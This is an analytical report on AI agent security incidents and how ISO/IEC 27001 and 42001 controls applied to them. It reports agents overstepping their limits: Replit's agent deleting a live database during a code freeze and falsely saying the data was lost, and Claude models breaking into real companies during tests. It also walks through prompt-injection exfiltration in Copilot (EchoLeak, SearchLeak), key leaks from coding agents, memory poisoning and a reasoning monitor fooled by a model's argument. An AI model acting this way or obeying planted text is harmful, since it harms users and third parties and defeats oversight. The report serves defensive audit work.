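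Reddy and Gujral nevertheless class the retrieval step as a breach of least privilege, because outside content entered an internal context. They would sort material by source and let Copilot use outside mail only when the user asks for it. Control 8.3 allows such a rule, since it refers to the company's own access policy, but does not require one. A drawback of the rule is that an employee who asked what a supplier had promised would get no answer from the supplier's emails without specifically requesting them.

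In the part on Teams, the audit report's entry for data leakage prevention cites a screenshot about encryption in transit, which is weak evidence for that control. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading data on its way to the recipient. In EchoLeak the attacker was the recipient, so encryption would only have protected the stolen text on its way to the attacker's server. The report does not present encryption as Microsoft's only measure against data leakage, and the content security policy was much more relevant.

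The link filter failed because of an ordinary software bug. Markdown's notation is public, and a tester could have listed every way of writing a link or an image and tried them all in an afternoon. 8.26 and 8.29 cover this kind of work, which requires no knowledge of language models. The classifier is harder to test because nobody can list every way of phrasing a request.

BSI's auditors saw evidence that Microsoft reviewed code, ran automated security checks, had outside firms carry out penetration tests and paid researchers who reported flaws. Microsoft also describes adversarial testing of Copilot before release, with thresholds for accepting the remaining risk, though its description does not give the thresholds. All this would comfortably satisfy 8.29, but Microsoft's tests either did not include or did not catch two cases that EchoLeak exposed.

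Monitoring would have had to distinguish the attack from ordinary mailbox searches and image requests. Reddy and Gujral suggest checking the content of answers, for example by flagging long random-looking strings that may be encoded data. Microsoft stores users' exchanges with Copilot and lets administrators search them, so customers had some material for an investigation, but an administrator would first have needed a reason to look. The evidence that BSI lists for alerts in Teams includes an alert about an overloaded processor, which confirms that alerts reach the staff but has no bearing on data leaving through a preview service.

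Reddy and Gujral also match every step to at least one control in NIST's catalogue. Like dig8ital's mapping, theirs shows only that the controls are relevant, and all of them could have been in place when the email arrived.

One audited process, the handling of vulnerability reports, did work, though slowly. Outside researchers knew where to report the flaw, Microsoft's response team took it seriously, and the company fixed it before any known theft. A company without such a process might have learned of EchoLeak from an attacker.

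### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that systems like Copilot are dangerous because they combine access to private data, exposure to content an attacker may have written, and some way of sending data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that any system with all three will have this kind of flaw. The trifecta closely resembles the Rule of Two that OWASP recommends, but it is narrower because it concerns only data theft. For example, an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions breaks the Rule of Two without meeting all three conditions of the trifecta.

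The third element is the easiest to miss. Copilot could not send email by itself at the time, but it could leak data by displaying an image. A useful review would therefore cover what leaves the network when the program shows an answer, as well as what the agent is allowed to do.

It is also the element that a company can most easily give up. Copilot would be pointless without access to private data, and of limited use if it ignored all mail from outside, but it loses little if its answers never load images from elsewhere. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar view in a comparison of defences, which they describe as theoretical. They expect that strict limits on what the browser may load would stop such an attack, but do not expect that separating trusted from untrusted text would be enough alone.

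Gruss told Goldman that the basic flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that the lasting fix is to redesign the models or the applications around them. Willison agrees about the cause but sees nothing new in it, and he rejects Aim's proposal to name the problem "LLM Scope Violation". Their diagnosis is persuasive. A company that uses Copilot cannot redesign the model, but it can find out which sites the answer window may contact.

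Microsoft had tried to remove the third element but failed because of two details, a second notation and an overly permissive list. A year later, researchers found another similar detail.

### SearchLeak, a year later

On 15 June 2026 the data security company Varonis disclosed a second chain of flaws in the same product. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that started with a link to Microsoft's own website. When the victim clicked it, Copilot's search page opened and carried out the request written in the link. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into the address of an image.

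Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. As before, the content security policy blocked unknown sites but permitted a Microsoft service that would fetch from them, this time Bing's search by image.

In the demonstration, the attacker obtained the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain login codes. Varonis says the same method could reach calendars and any files the victim could open. According to The Next Web, Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft has since fixed it.

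SearchLeak was weaker than EchoLeak in that it needed a click, but it was in some ways harder to defend against. Marking outside email as untrusted would not have stopped it, because the attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. Training staff to distrust unfamiliar links would have helped little, since the link led to a genuine Microsoft address.

After EchoLeak, a review of every permitted site for services that fetch outside addresses would probably have found Bing. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company that finds a nonconformity to check whether similar ones exist. But a software flaw is not automatically a nonconformity, so an auditor could not have insisted on that review under the clause. The auditor could have requested it as evidence under control 8.29, but Microsoft could have offered other tests instead.

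Copilot also passed its second ISO/IEC 42001 audit in 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditor recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, and that Microsoft had added a structured method for identifying harms before release. Varonis does not state when it reported SearchLeak or how long the flaw had existed, so it is unclear whether the audited product contained it.

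### Injection flaws without a CVE number

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both have entries in the CVE list, but a group of similar flaws in coding agents apparently does not. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, published an attack called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

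All three work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can report a problem or propose a change on a public project, and the agents read these texts while running in an environment that holds secret keys. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, text planted in a problem report made Google's agent publish its key in a public comment. This is another case of the lethal trifecta, but the data leaked through a comment instead of the image.

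GitHub's agent had three further protections, which filtered the secrets available to it, scanned its output for keys and restricted its network access. Guan reports getting past all three. The scan and the network restriction are the sort of measures a company might list under 8.12, so their failure suggests that conventional controls may not always contain a successful injection.

The companies accepted the reports and paid rewards, which BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* lists as $100 from Anthropic in November 2025, $1,337 from Google in January 2026 and $500 from GitHub in March 2026. Guan's account confirms the amount from Google. The evidence on the missing CVE numbers is thinner. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published a security advisory.

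If that is right, it undermines the usual way of meeting control 8.8, which is to scan for publicly listed flaws. An unlisted flaw does not appear in the scan, so it does not trigger a deadline for a fix. A company can then show its auditor a clean report even though an agent that leaks keys is running on its projects.

The CVE numbers went to the flaws for which customers needed them least. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed EchoLeak there for all customers, who had nothing to install. The public record lists no version number that a scanner could look for. Yet according to GCVE, in November 2026, a year and a half after the fix, an automated forecast still put the chance of exploitation within the next month at about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of listed flaws. Companies that rank their work by such forecasts would be spending time on a flaw that has already been fixed.

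The coding agents are different because customers add at least two of them, Anthropic's and Google's, to their own automated jobs and choose the version. A company that pins a version to avoid silent updates could stay on a vulnerable one without being notified that a safer one exists.

CVE numbers suit defects that a patch removes, so there is a reasonable case for assigning them sparingly. A number for models' general tendency to follow planted text would never be closed. But Guan reported specific ways that specific products leaked their keys, and BestHub records fixes for at least two of them. Microsoft also gave EchoLeak a CVE number, even though it relied on the same general weakness.

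Deadlines can also start too late even when a flaw has a CVE number. BSI's report on Microsoft 365 sets a 30-day target for serious vulnerabilities, counted from the release of a patch, and lists "No Patch Available" as a reason for an exception. That is sensible for software bought from others, but when the flaw is in a company's own agent, it doesn't limit how long the company can take to produce the patch. Nearly all of EchoLeak's exposure fell in the months before a patch existed.

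Control 8.8 does not mention the CVE list, so a company can meet it in a better way. The company could keep an inventory of its agents and their components, follow suppliers' release notes and the work of researchers who test such products, and count its deadline from the day it learns of a flaw. An auditor could check this by asking for the last agent flaw the company dealt with before it had a CVE number, or without one.

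## "Summarize with AI" buttons that wrote to assistants' memory

In a blog post on 10 February, Microsoft (2026) described ordinary companies trying to add entries to assistants' memory, rather than extract data as EchoLeak did. Their websites carried "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request. The request was to summarize the page and also to remember the company, for example as "a trusted source for citations".

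Microsoft's researchers had spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found 50 distinct instructions of this kind (the post's introduction gives "over 50") from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The buttons work because many assistants accept a prompt in a web address. The post shows the address formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, but doesn't break the 50 instructions down by assistant.

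Most of the instructions were meant to get assistants to recommend the business in the future. A financial blog tried to make itself their go-to source on cryptocurrency, and a health service tried to have them remember it as a source of expertise. The most aggressive examples tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising. Microsoft found only real businesses behind the buttons, including a security vendor, and traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a ready-made package for adding the buttons to a website.

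These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or how many later answers changed because of it. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred. Its only example of a saved entry is from a demonstration with a fictional website. At least thirty-one companies tried this, but there may be more, because the search covered only links in email and would have missed buttons that existed only on web pages.

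As in SearchLeak, the planted words arrived as the user's own request, so marking outside content as untrusted would not have caught them. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, if the security vendor held one, would have covered risks to the vendor's own information, not what its website did to visitors' assistants.

### How a web page becomes a user's preference

According to the security company Tenable, ChatGPT's memory is on by default. The model saves what the user asks it to remember and anything else it classifies as important. ChatGPT adds the saved entries to the context of every conversation, so a sentence it read once can influence answers for months.

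*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing instruction from its developer to save whatever seems relevant. It may summarize a long session when the context fills up, or turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. Only the first requires a suspicious word such as "remember". To exploit the other three, an attacker can state a false fact that looks worth keeping.

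A memory entry usually doesn't record where it came from. An email has a sender and a web page has an address, but the entry may contain only "The user prefers Relecloud for cloud services". When the model reads it in a later session, it looks the same as a preference the user expressed. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking the origin of entries.

Many companies connect an assistant to a shared document index, a searchable collection of manuals, policies and other files. A false document in the index can mislead every employee who asks about its subject, but people choose the files, each file has a name and usually an owner, and correcting the file corrects the answers. Although a false entry in the assistant's memory for one user misleads only that user, the assistant wrote the entry and nobody else is likely to look at it.

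Some memory stores combine the two. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a hospital system in which the agent writes the entries itself and all the staff share them, so one user can plant an entry that gives a colleague the wrong patient's records. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that screens what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. The article counts both conversation histories and document indexes as memory. That is reasonable for a screening tool, but the difference matters for an audit, because a company can put an index under its ordinary document controls, whereas 400 employees' personal memories have no comparable owner.

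### The 2024 attacks on ChatGPT

The weakness was public well before the buttons appeared. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. The model saves memories with a tool named "bio", as he explained in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*. He reported the problem to OpenAI in May, and the company closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security.

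In June he sent OpenAI a more serious version, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory made ChatGPT add an invisible image to every answer, with the user's messages in the image's address. After a single visit to a malicious page, everything the user typed in later conversations went to the attacker.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by blocking the images that could carry data out of it. It had introduced a check on image addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version, and had then released new apps without the check. After the fix, according to Embrace The Red, a website could still write anything to ChatGPT's memory.

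OpenAI's decision in May shows how a company can leave a flaw like this outside its security process without breaking its own rules. Control 8.8 of ISO/IEC 27001 applies to technical vulnerabilities, so if the company files a report under model behaviour, no deadline starts and the flaw never appears in the list an auditor samples. Rehberger had to combine the false memory with a data leak before OpenAI treated it as a vulnerability.

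### How often a planted memory takes effect

Chu found no benchmark that covered such delayed attacks, but researchers have since released several. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and paired 700 documents with false memories about the user. These included preferences or beliefs, such as a favourite brand, and memories about actions, such as always uploading exported files to a particular address.

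The researchers separately measured whether the assistant saved the false memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it. For the last two steps, they inserted the memory themselves so that models that rarely saved it faced the same test as the others. The table shows results for two of the six models.

| What the researchers measured | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
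|---|---|---|
| Saved a false preference or belief | 99.8% | 64.2% |
| Saved a false instruction about actions | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| Used a retrieved false preference, related request | 54% | 69% |
| Followed a retrieved false instruction, related request | 79% | 60% |
| Followed a retrieved false instruction, unrelated request | 13% | 6% |

Claude was much better at refusing to save false instructions, but it followed most of them once they were in its memory. A company that tested only whether its agent saves planted text would miss this.

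Across all six models and all three steps, the attack success rate for related requests was 41–74% for preferences and beliefs and 3–66% for actions. For unrelated requests it never exceeded 5%, because the assistants retrieved the false entry at most 18% of the time and used a retrieved entry at most 17% of the time. Chu describes poisoned memories that take effect in a completely unrelated session weeks later. These results suggest that the later session usually has to concern the same subject. That offers little protection, because the attacker chooses the subject and can, for example, plant a false account number that only has to be retrieved when somebody pays the supplier.

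Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand in the live versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked in each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how common it is.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows how the effect fades in a longer experiment. The researchers planted one text in an agent's first task and tracked its effect for up to 60 sessions, using five memory systems and GPT-5.6 Luna. When the tasks all belonged to one kind of work, such as banking, the agent pursued the attacker's aim in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the text's wording for each system, the range was 9–46%.

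In a test that was harder for the attacker, the researchers mixed four kinds of work and first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The attack then affected 0–5% of tasks, a lower share for every system than without those conversations. But in 45% of runs with one system, Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once, which is enough for payment fraud.

Sunil and colleagues found something similar in their hospital system. The attack succeeded on GPT-4o mini 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient. The model is old and the test involved a single pair of patients, but the result is consistent with the other study. A new employee's assistant is probably easier to poison than one with a year of notes, so a test report should state how full the memory was.

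The design of an agent's memory also affects how vulnerable it is to planted text. Dash and colleagues compared two agents running on the same model, OpenClaw and HERMES. Planted text reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of tests and HERMES's in 67%. Once there, it affected later behaviour 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. An auditor could determine from a product's configuration how freely it saves to memory and when it loads what it saved.

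### Defences and the mail assistant

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) ran the experiment closest to the mail assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They gave agents a simulated working week of mail and meetings, then sent emails and calendar invitations containing false information, such as a colleague's new address. The agents saved the planted text about 98% of the time and, on average, acted on it later about 60% of the time.

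For comparison, the researchers used a standard injection text from an older public benchmark. Agents saved it about as often, but it took effect in later sessions at most 17% of the time because its wording did not match what users later asked about. The software company's fifty test emails also came from a public collection, so they could make its assistant's memory look much safer than it is.

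Filters designed for prompt injection did poorly against polite wording. In the same study, ChatGPT, when asked to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. The second kind is hard to filter because legitimate emails can make similar claims, such as that a supplier has changed banks.

Screening the memory itself works better. Torres and colleagues had one model judge each note before the agent saved it and again before the agent used it, based partly on who had supplied the information. With their strictest settings, the attacks' average success rate fell below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on the fourth. They did not test attackers who knew about the screening. In *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, cleaning the memory still left 27% of attacks successful overall and 37%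 at the hardest level.

Pulipaka and colleagues did test adaptive attacks. They gave the models carefully tuned standing instructions not to save memories when prompted by a document. On Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, this cut the rate at which the model saved false preferences from 95% to about 6%. When the researchers let the attack adapt to these instructions, the rate rose to 65%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it stayed at zero. A supplier's test result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how well the same defence works on another.

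### Controls for records that people change on purpose

The Annex A controls that should protect a memory are based on the assumption that someone intended each change to a record, as when a clerk updates an account number, or that an unauthorised change will look different from the rest, as when an intruder breaks in and alters the number. In memory poisoning, however, an authorised program makes the change through its normal interface while the legitimate user is signed in.

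| Control | How it helps with ordinary records | What happens with a false memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8.15, logging | Shows which clerk changed the account number | Shows that the assistant saved a note, as it does every day |
| 8.13, backup | Restores the correct number after damage | Every copy made since the attack contains the false note |
| 8.10, information deletion | Removes data the company no longer needs | Deleting the email leaves the note in place |
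| 5.33, protection of records | Guards against falsification | The note is false but nobody has tampered with it since the assistant saved it |

Annex A has no control specifically on data integrity, and control 5.33 is the nearest. A company might meet it with checksums, which show whether a stored record has changed, but they would not detect the false note because it was already false when it was stored.

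Deleting a false note may also not be enough, because an agent that acts on the note may record what it did and so create another. Yang and colleagues found that, with the refined attack texts, such copies played a part in 37–63% of the sessions in which the planted content resurfaced. In those cases, removing the original entry would have left planted content in memory. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Users can spot an odd remark about a cloud provider this way, but they are less likely to notice one planted account number among thirty.

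ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, because one of its data controls, A.7.5, requires a process for recording the provenance of data used in AI systems. The notes an assistant saves to memory fit that wording. Companies tend to associate provenance with training data, though, and an auditor could accept a process that covers only that.

### What to log when an agent saves a note

The OWASP AI Exchange lists five things to record for each memory write. The table fills them in for the false account number.

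| Field | Example | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Email from the supposed supplier | Find other users who received it |
| Writer | The assistant, in one user's session | See whose authority it used |
| Time | 2 March, 09:14 | Match the note with other events |
| Store | That user's personal notes | Know which memory to clean |
| Content hash or summary | A short code computed from the note's text | Find identical notes and check for later changes |

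A hash exposes nothing confidential, but nobody can reconstruct a note from it. If the user deletes the note, a summary is more useful.

The source is the most valuable field and the hardest to fill in correctly. Dash and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably identify which part of its context information came from. The program around the model can list everything the assistant read in that session, which might be forty emails. The program should make this list without asking the model, since a hijacked model could give the wrong source. For a "Summarize with AI" button, even an accurate log would show the user's own request as the source unless the program also recorded the link that opened the session.

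An ISO auditor might not ask for any of this. Control 8.15 requires logs but doesn't mention memory writes, so an auditor could reasonably accept a central log of tool calls as evidence of compliance. If the company had listed memory poisoning in its risk register with logging as the treatment, as the software company did, the auditor would have firmer grounds to ask.

She could then choose eight notes from the assistant's memory and ask the company to show where each came from. Unlike blocking eight emails, tracing eight notes is good evidence about the rest, because the program records every note the same way, whether or not an attacker is behind it. The test would take less than an hour and would show that the company can investigate a false note, but not that the assistant would refuse to save one.

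### An incident that outlasts the logs

Suppose the software company records all five fields and keeps its logs for 90 days. ISO/IEC 27001 sets no retention period, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends only a period long enough for analysis and in line with legal and contractual requirements.

| Date | Event | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An email gives a supplier's "new" account number, and the assistant saves it | Email, note and log entry |
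| 9 March | The user deletes the email, which soon leaves the trash folder | Note and log entry |
| 31 May | The log entry reaches 90 days and the system erases it | Note |
| 15 June | The assistant drafts a payment using the note, and the user approves it | Note and a log of the payment |
| 20 July | The real supplier asks for its money, and the investigation begins | Note and a log of the payment |

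By 20 July the note is 140 days old. The investigators can see that the assistant took the account number from its memory, but not who put it there. They can't search for other customers who received the same email, because they don't know which email to look for. The company has followed its logging policy throughout, and an auditor who visited in April would have found complete records.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends forensic holds, which suspend the routine deletion of logs during an investigation. A hold placed on 20 July would save the record of the payment but would come seven weeks too late to save the record of the note. Searching email for suspicious links would not help either, because the ready-made searches Microsoft offers its customers for "Summarize with AI" links cover at most the past 30 days.

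Backups would help narrow down when the note was written. If the company keeps monthly copies of the memory store for a year, the investigators can see that the note is missing on 1 March and present on 1 April. They could then restore the mailbox from early March, if the mail backups go back that far and captured the email in the week before the user deleted it.

Keeping all logs for several years would solve the problem, but they would hold details of other people's mail that the company has good reason to delete. A less intrusive solution is to store the source, writer and time with the note itself, in fields that the program fills in and the model can't edit. The evidence then lasts as long as the note, and the approval screen on 15 June could have shown the user that the account number came from an outside email on 2 March.

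## Amazon Q, Replit and Claude: agents that did harm with permitted tools

The attacks on Copilot and on assistants' memories relied on text planted by an outsider, but agents can also misuse their tools without an attacker. In July 2025 an intruder added instructions to wipe computers to Amazon's coding assistant. The same month, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies during security tests that should have involved only fictional ones.

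### Amazon Q: a hostile change in an official release

Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, can run commands on a programmer's computer and is available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that an intruder had added instructions to the extension for the agent to return the machine to "a near-factory state", and that Amazon had then released this version to users.

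The malicious content was largely a paragraph of English. Users had already installed an agent that could delete files on request, so the intruder did not have to write a program to do it. The agent would have acted with each programmer's permissions, which often allow deleting cloud resources as well as local files. A scanner that looks for known malicious code would probably have found little to flag.

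AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the change to an overly permissive GitHub access token in the extension's build configuration. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one. A companion AWS bulletin (2025) notes that the weakness in AWS's build service allowed unapproved changes only in projects that lacked sufficient controls on their repositories and credentials.

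According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the flaw's entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, the added code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error made its call to the agent fail, so the instructions never reached the agent. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' environments. SC Media quotes the attacker as saying that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning. Whether the error was deliberate or careless, the attacker made it, and AWS does not credit any of its own safeguards with stopping the code.

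Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 covers this failure fairly directly. Control 8.4 requires a company to manage who can change its source code, 8.2 restricts privileged access, and 8.32 requires changes to follow a set procedure. A company that applied all three well would not let a single token add code that reached users without review.

AWS also held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covered the product. Ravasa and Parulekar (2025) report in *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with four additional services* that the certifier EY CertifyPoint added four services to the certificate in February 2025 and recorded no findings. An AWS News Feed (2025) summary with the same title names Amazon Q Developer as one of the four. AWS counts every feature of a listed service as in scope unless it says otherwise, so the certificate presumably covered the extension too.

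The remaining gap is in the audit's testing. An auditor who examines change management typically picks some past changes and asks who approved each one. In February 2025, every sampled change could have had proper approval, because nobody had yet abused the token. The auditor would have learned more by checking the token's permissions and the release settings, which would have shown whether a change could reach users without approval. But AWS's certificate covers well over a hundred services, so a sample was unlikely to include this token. On a copy of AWS's certificate for a related cloud security scheme, EY CertifyPoint cites the "inherent limitations of sample-based certification assessments" and disclaims any assurance about the company's performance.

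The certifier reissued AWS's certificates on 13 August 2025, three weeks after the bulletin. AWS says the purpose of the audit was to add two unrelated services, so the new date is not evidence that auditors reviewed the incident. In January 2026, after researchers had shown that build settings in other AWS repositories were misconfigured, AWS reported that it had audited all the open-source repositories it manages. A similar audit of build settings could have found the token before anyone used it.

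### Replit: a code freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit runs a platform where people build and publish software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an application there when the agent deleted the application's production (live) database. By SaaStr's count, the database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

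Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, its answers described panicking at empty query results and running commands without authorisation. These answers are weak evidence about the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. SaaStr's own list of causes is more useful. Development and live use shared a single database, which SaaStr had not realised, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Replit offered no way to enforce it.

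The agent also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the false statement better than an intention to deceive. The Stack dismissed the affair as "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" (vibe coding means building software by chatting with an agent). That is fair as far as lasting damage goes, because the backups worked. But they helped only because Lemkin eventually disbelieved the agent, and another customer might have given up on the data.

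Control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27001, one of the clearest in Annex A, requires a company to separate its development, testing and production environments. An auditor can check this by looking up which database each environment uses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating customers' databases within days. Replit says the agent now works on the development database and, for most applications, can read live data only through a read-only copy. A command to delete the live data would therefore fail, whatever led the agent to issue it.

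Replit's pages don't mention an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the company itself. *Information Security* mentions the standard only to note that Google Cloud, which hosts the platform, is certified, and a buyer skimming the page could easily think Replit is too. Replit does have a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which *August 22, 2025* (2025) announced about five weeks after the deletion, following a 12-month audit with "zero exceptions or comments". Replit doesn't give the dates of the audit period, but all or nearly all of it must have fallen before the company began separating the databases.

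The clean result may still have been correct. Accountants test the controls that a company describes for its own system, and Replit could have kept its own development and production environments strictly apart while giving each customer one database for both. The harm therefore fell outside what the accountants examined. SaaStr was the party that needed control 8.31, but could not easily apply it on a platform that did not separate development from production.

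Some of this difficulty remains under Replit's current division of responsibilities. Replit makes customers responsible for approving sensitive actions that the agent proposes. Its examples are publishing an application, changing secrets and making outbound calls. They don't include deleting data, though the list may not be complete. Customers can take on this responsibility only when the platform stops and asks for approval.

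### Claude: security tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that the models had no internet access. However, a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by an outside firm called Irregular, connected to the internet without either company knowing.

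Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

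| Model | What happened to outsiders | How the model responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It downloaded user data in bulk from a company that shared the fictional target's name, and deleted records | It recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's database | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
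| An internal research model | It got into the accounts of unrelated organisations | It stopped, but in most reruns of the same situation it carried on |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth; the model had tried and failed to abort the task |

Control 8.22, on network segregation, should have applied. It requires a company to separate groups of services, users and systems on its networks, and the test environments needed to be separated from everything else. An engineer can check this by trying to open an ordinary website from inside a test environment.

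Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. An annual audit could confirm that these checks take place, but the auditor's own check of the isolation would be out of date after the next change.

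The environments were probably outside the scope of Anthropic's certificates as well. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 for its commercial products, such as its API. A partner's test environment for unreleased models is not obviously part of any of these products. The supplier controls in ISO/IEC 27001, 5.19 to 5.22, could have covered the environment, but they are worded generally and don't mention isolating a test.

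Including the environments might not have changed much. They ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so an assessor worried about Anthropic's information could reasonably have rated them low risk. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk.

### Whether better containment would have been enough

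Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees these incidents mainly as failures of containment, and argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Anthropic agrees that isolated environments would have prevented its four incidents. The OpenAI case is less reassuring because its models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

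In July, Anthropic, too, described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew that judgement in September after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

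Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in these reruns, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the original prompts had said which systems the models could attack. A paragraph listing them might have prevented the incident that did the most damage to a single company's data. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the permitted targets and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false.

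In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught them. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. A company that offers such reasoning logs as evidence for control 8.16, on monitoring, should therefore also record the agent's network activity, since the model's reasoning would not have changed a record of its connections to unfamiliar companies.

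### What a permission check cannot decide

A permission check compares a request with a rule, which typically specifies who can take which action on which resource. In the Replit case, the account that sent the command to delete records had the right to delete them, so the database carried it out. The day before, the same command might have been a sensible way to clear out test data.

The mail assistant raises the same problem when it emails the whole address book about a moved meeting. The mail server runs the same check on that message as on a notice of a new office address, which every client should receive, and allows both.

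Least privilege solves the problem when an agent can do its work without the dangerous permission. Replit's read-only copy is an example, although an agent that cannot change live data also cannot repair it. Other agents need dangerous permissions for their main task. A coding agent has to delete files, and a model in a hacking test has to attack a target.

Many products therefore let an agent take apparently safe actions freely and require it to ask the user about the rest, but it is hard to tell which actions are safe. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin issued three months after the wiping incident, covers ordinary commands such as those for searching files and displaying text. The products could run these commands without asking the user, and researchers had shown that planted instructions could put them to harmful use. Approving commands by name doesn't prevent this,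 because the same search command is allowed whether the instruction comes from a programmer or an attacker.

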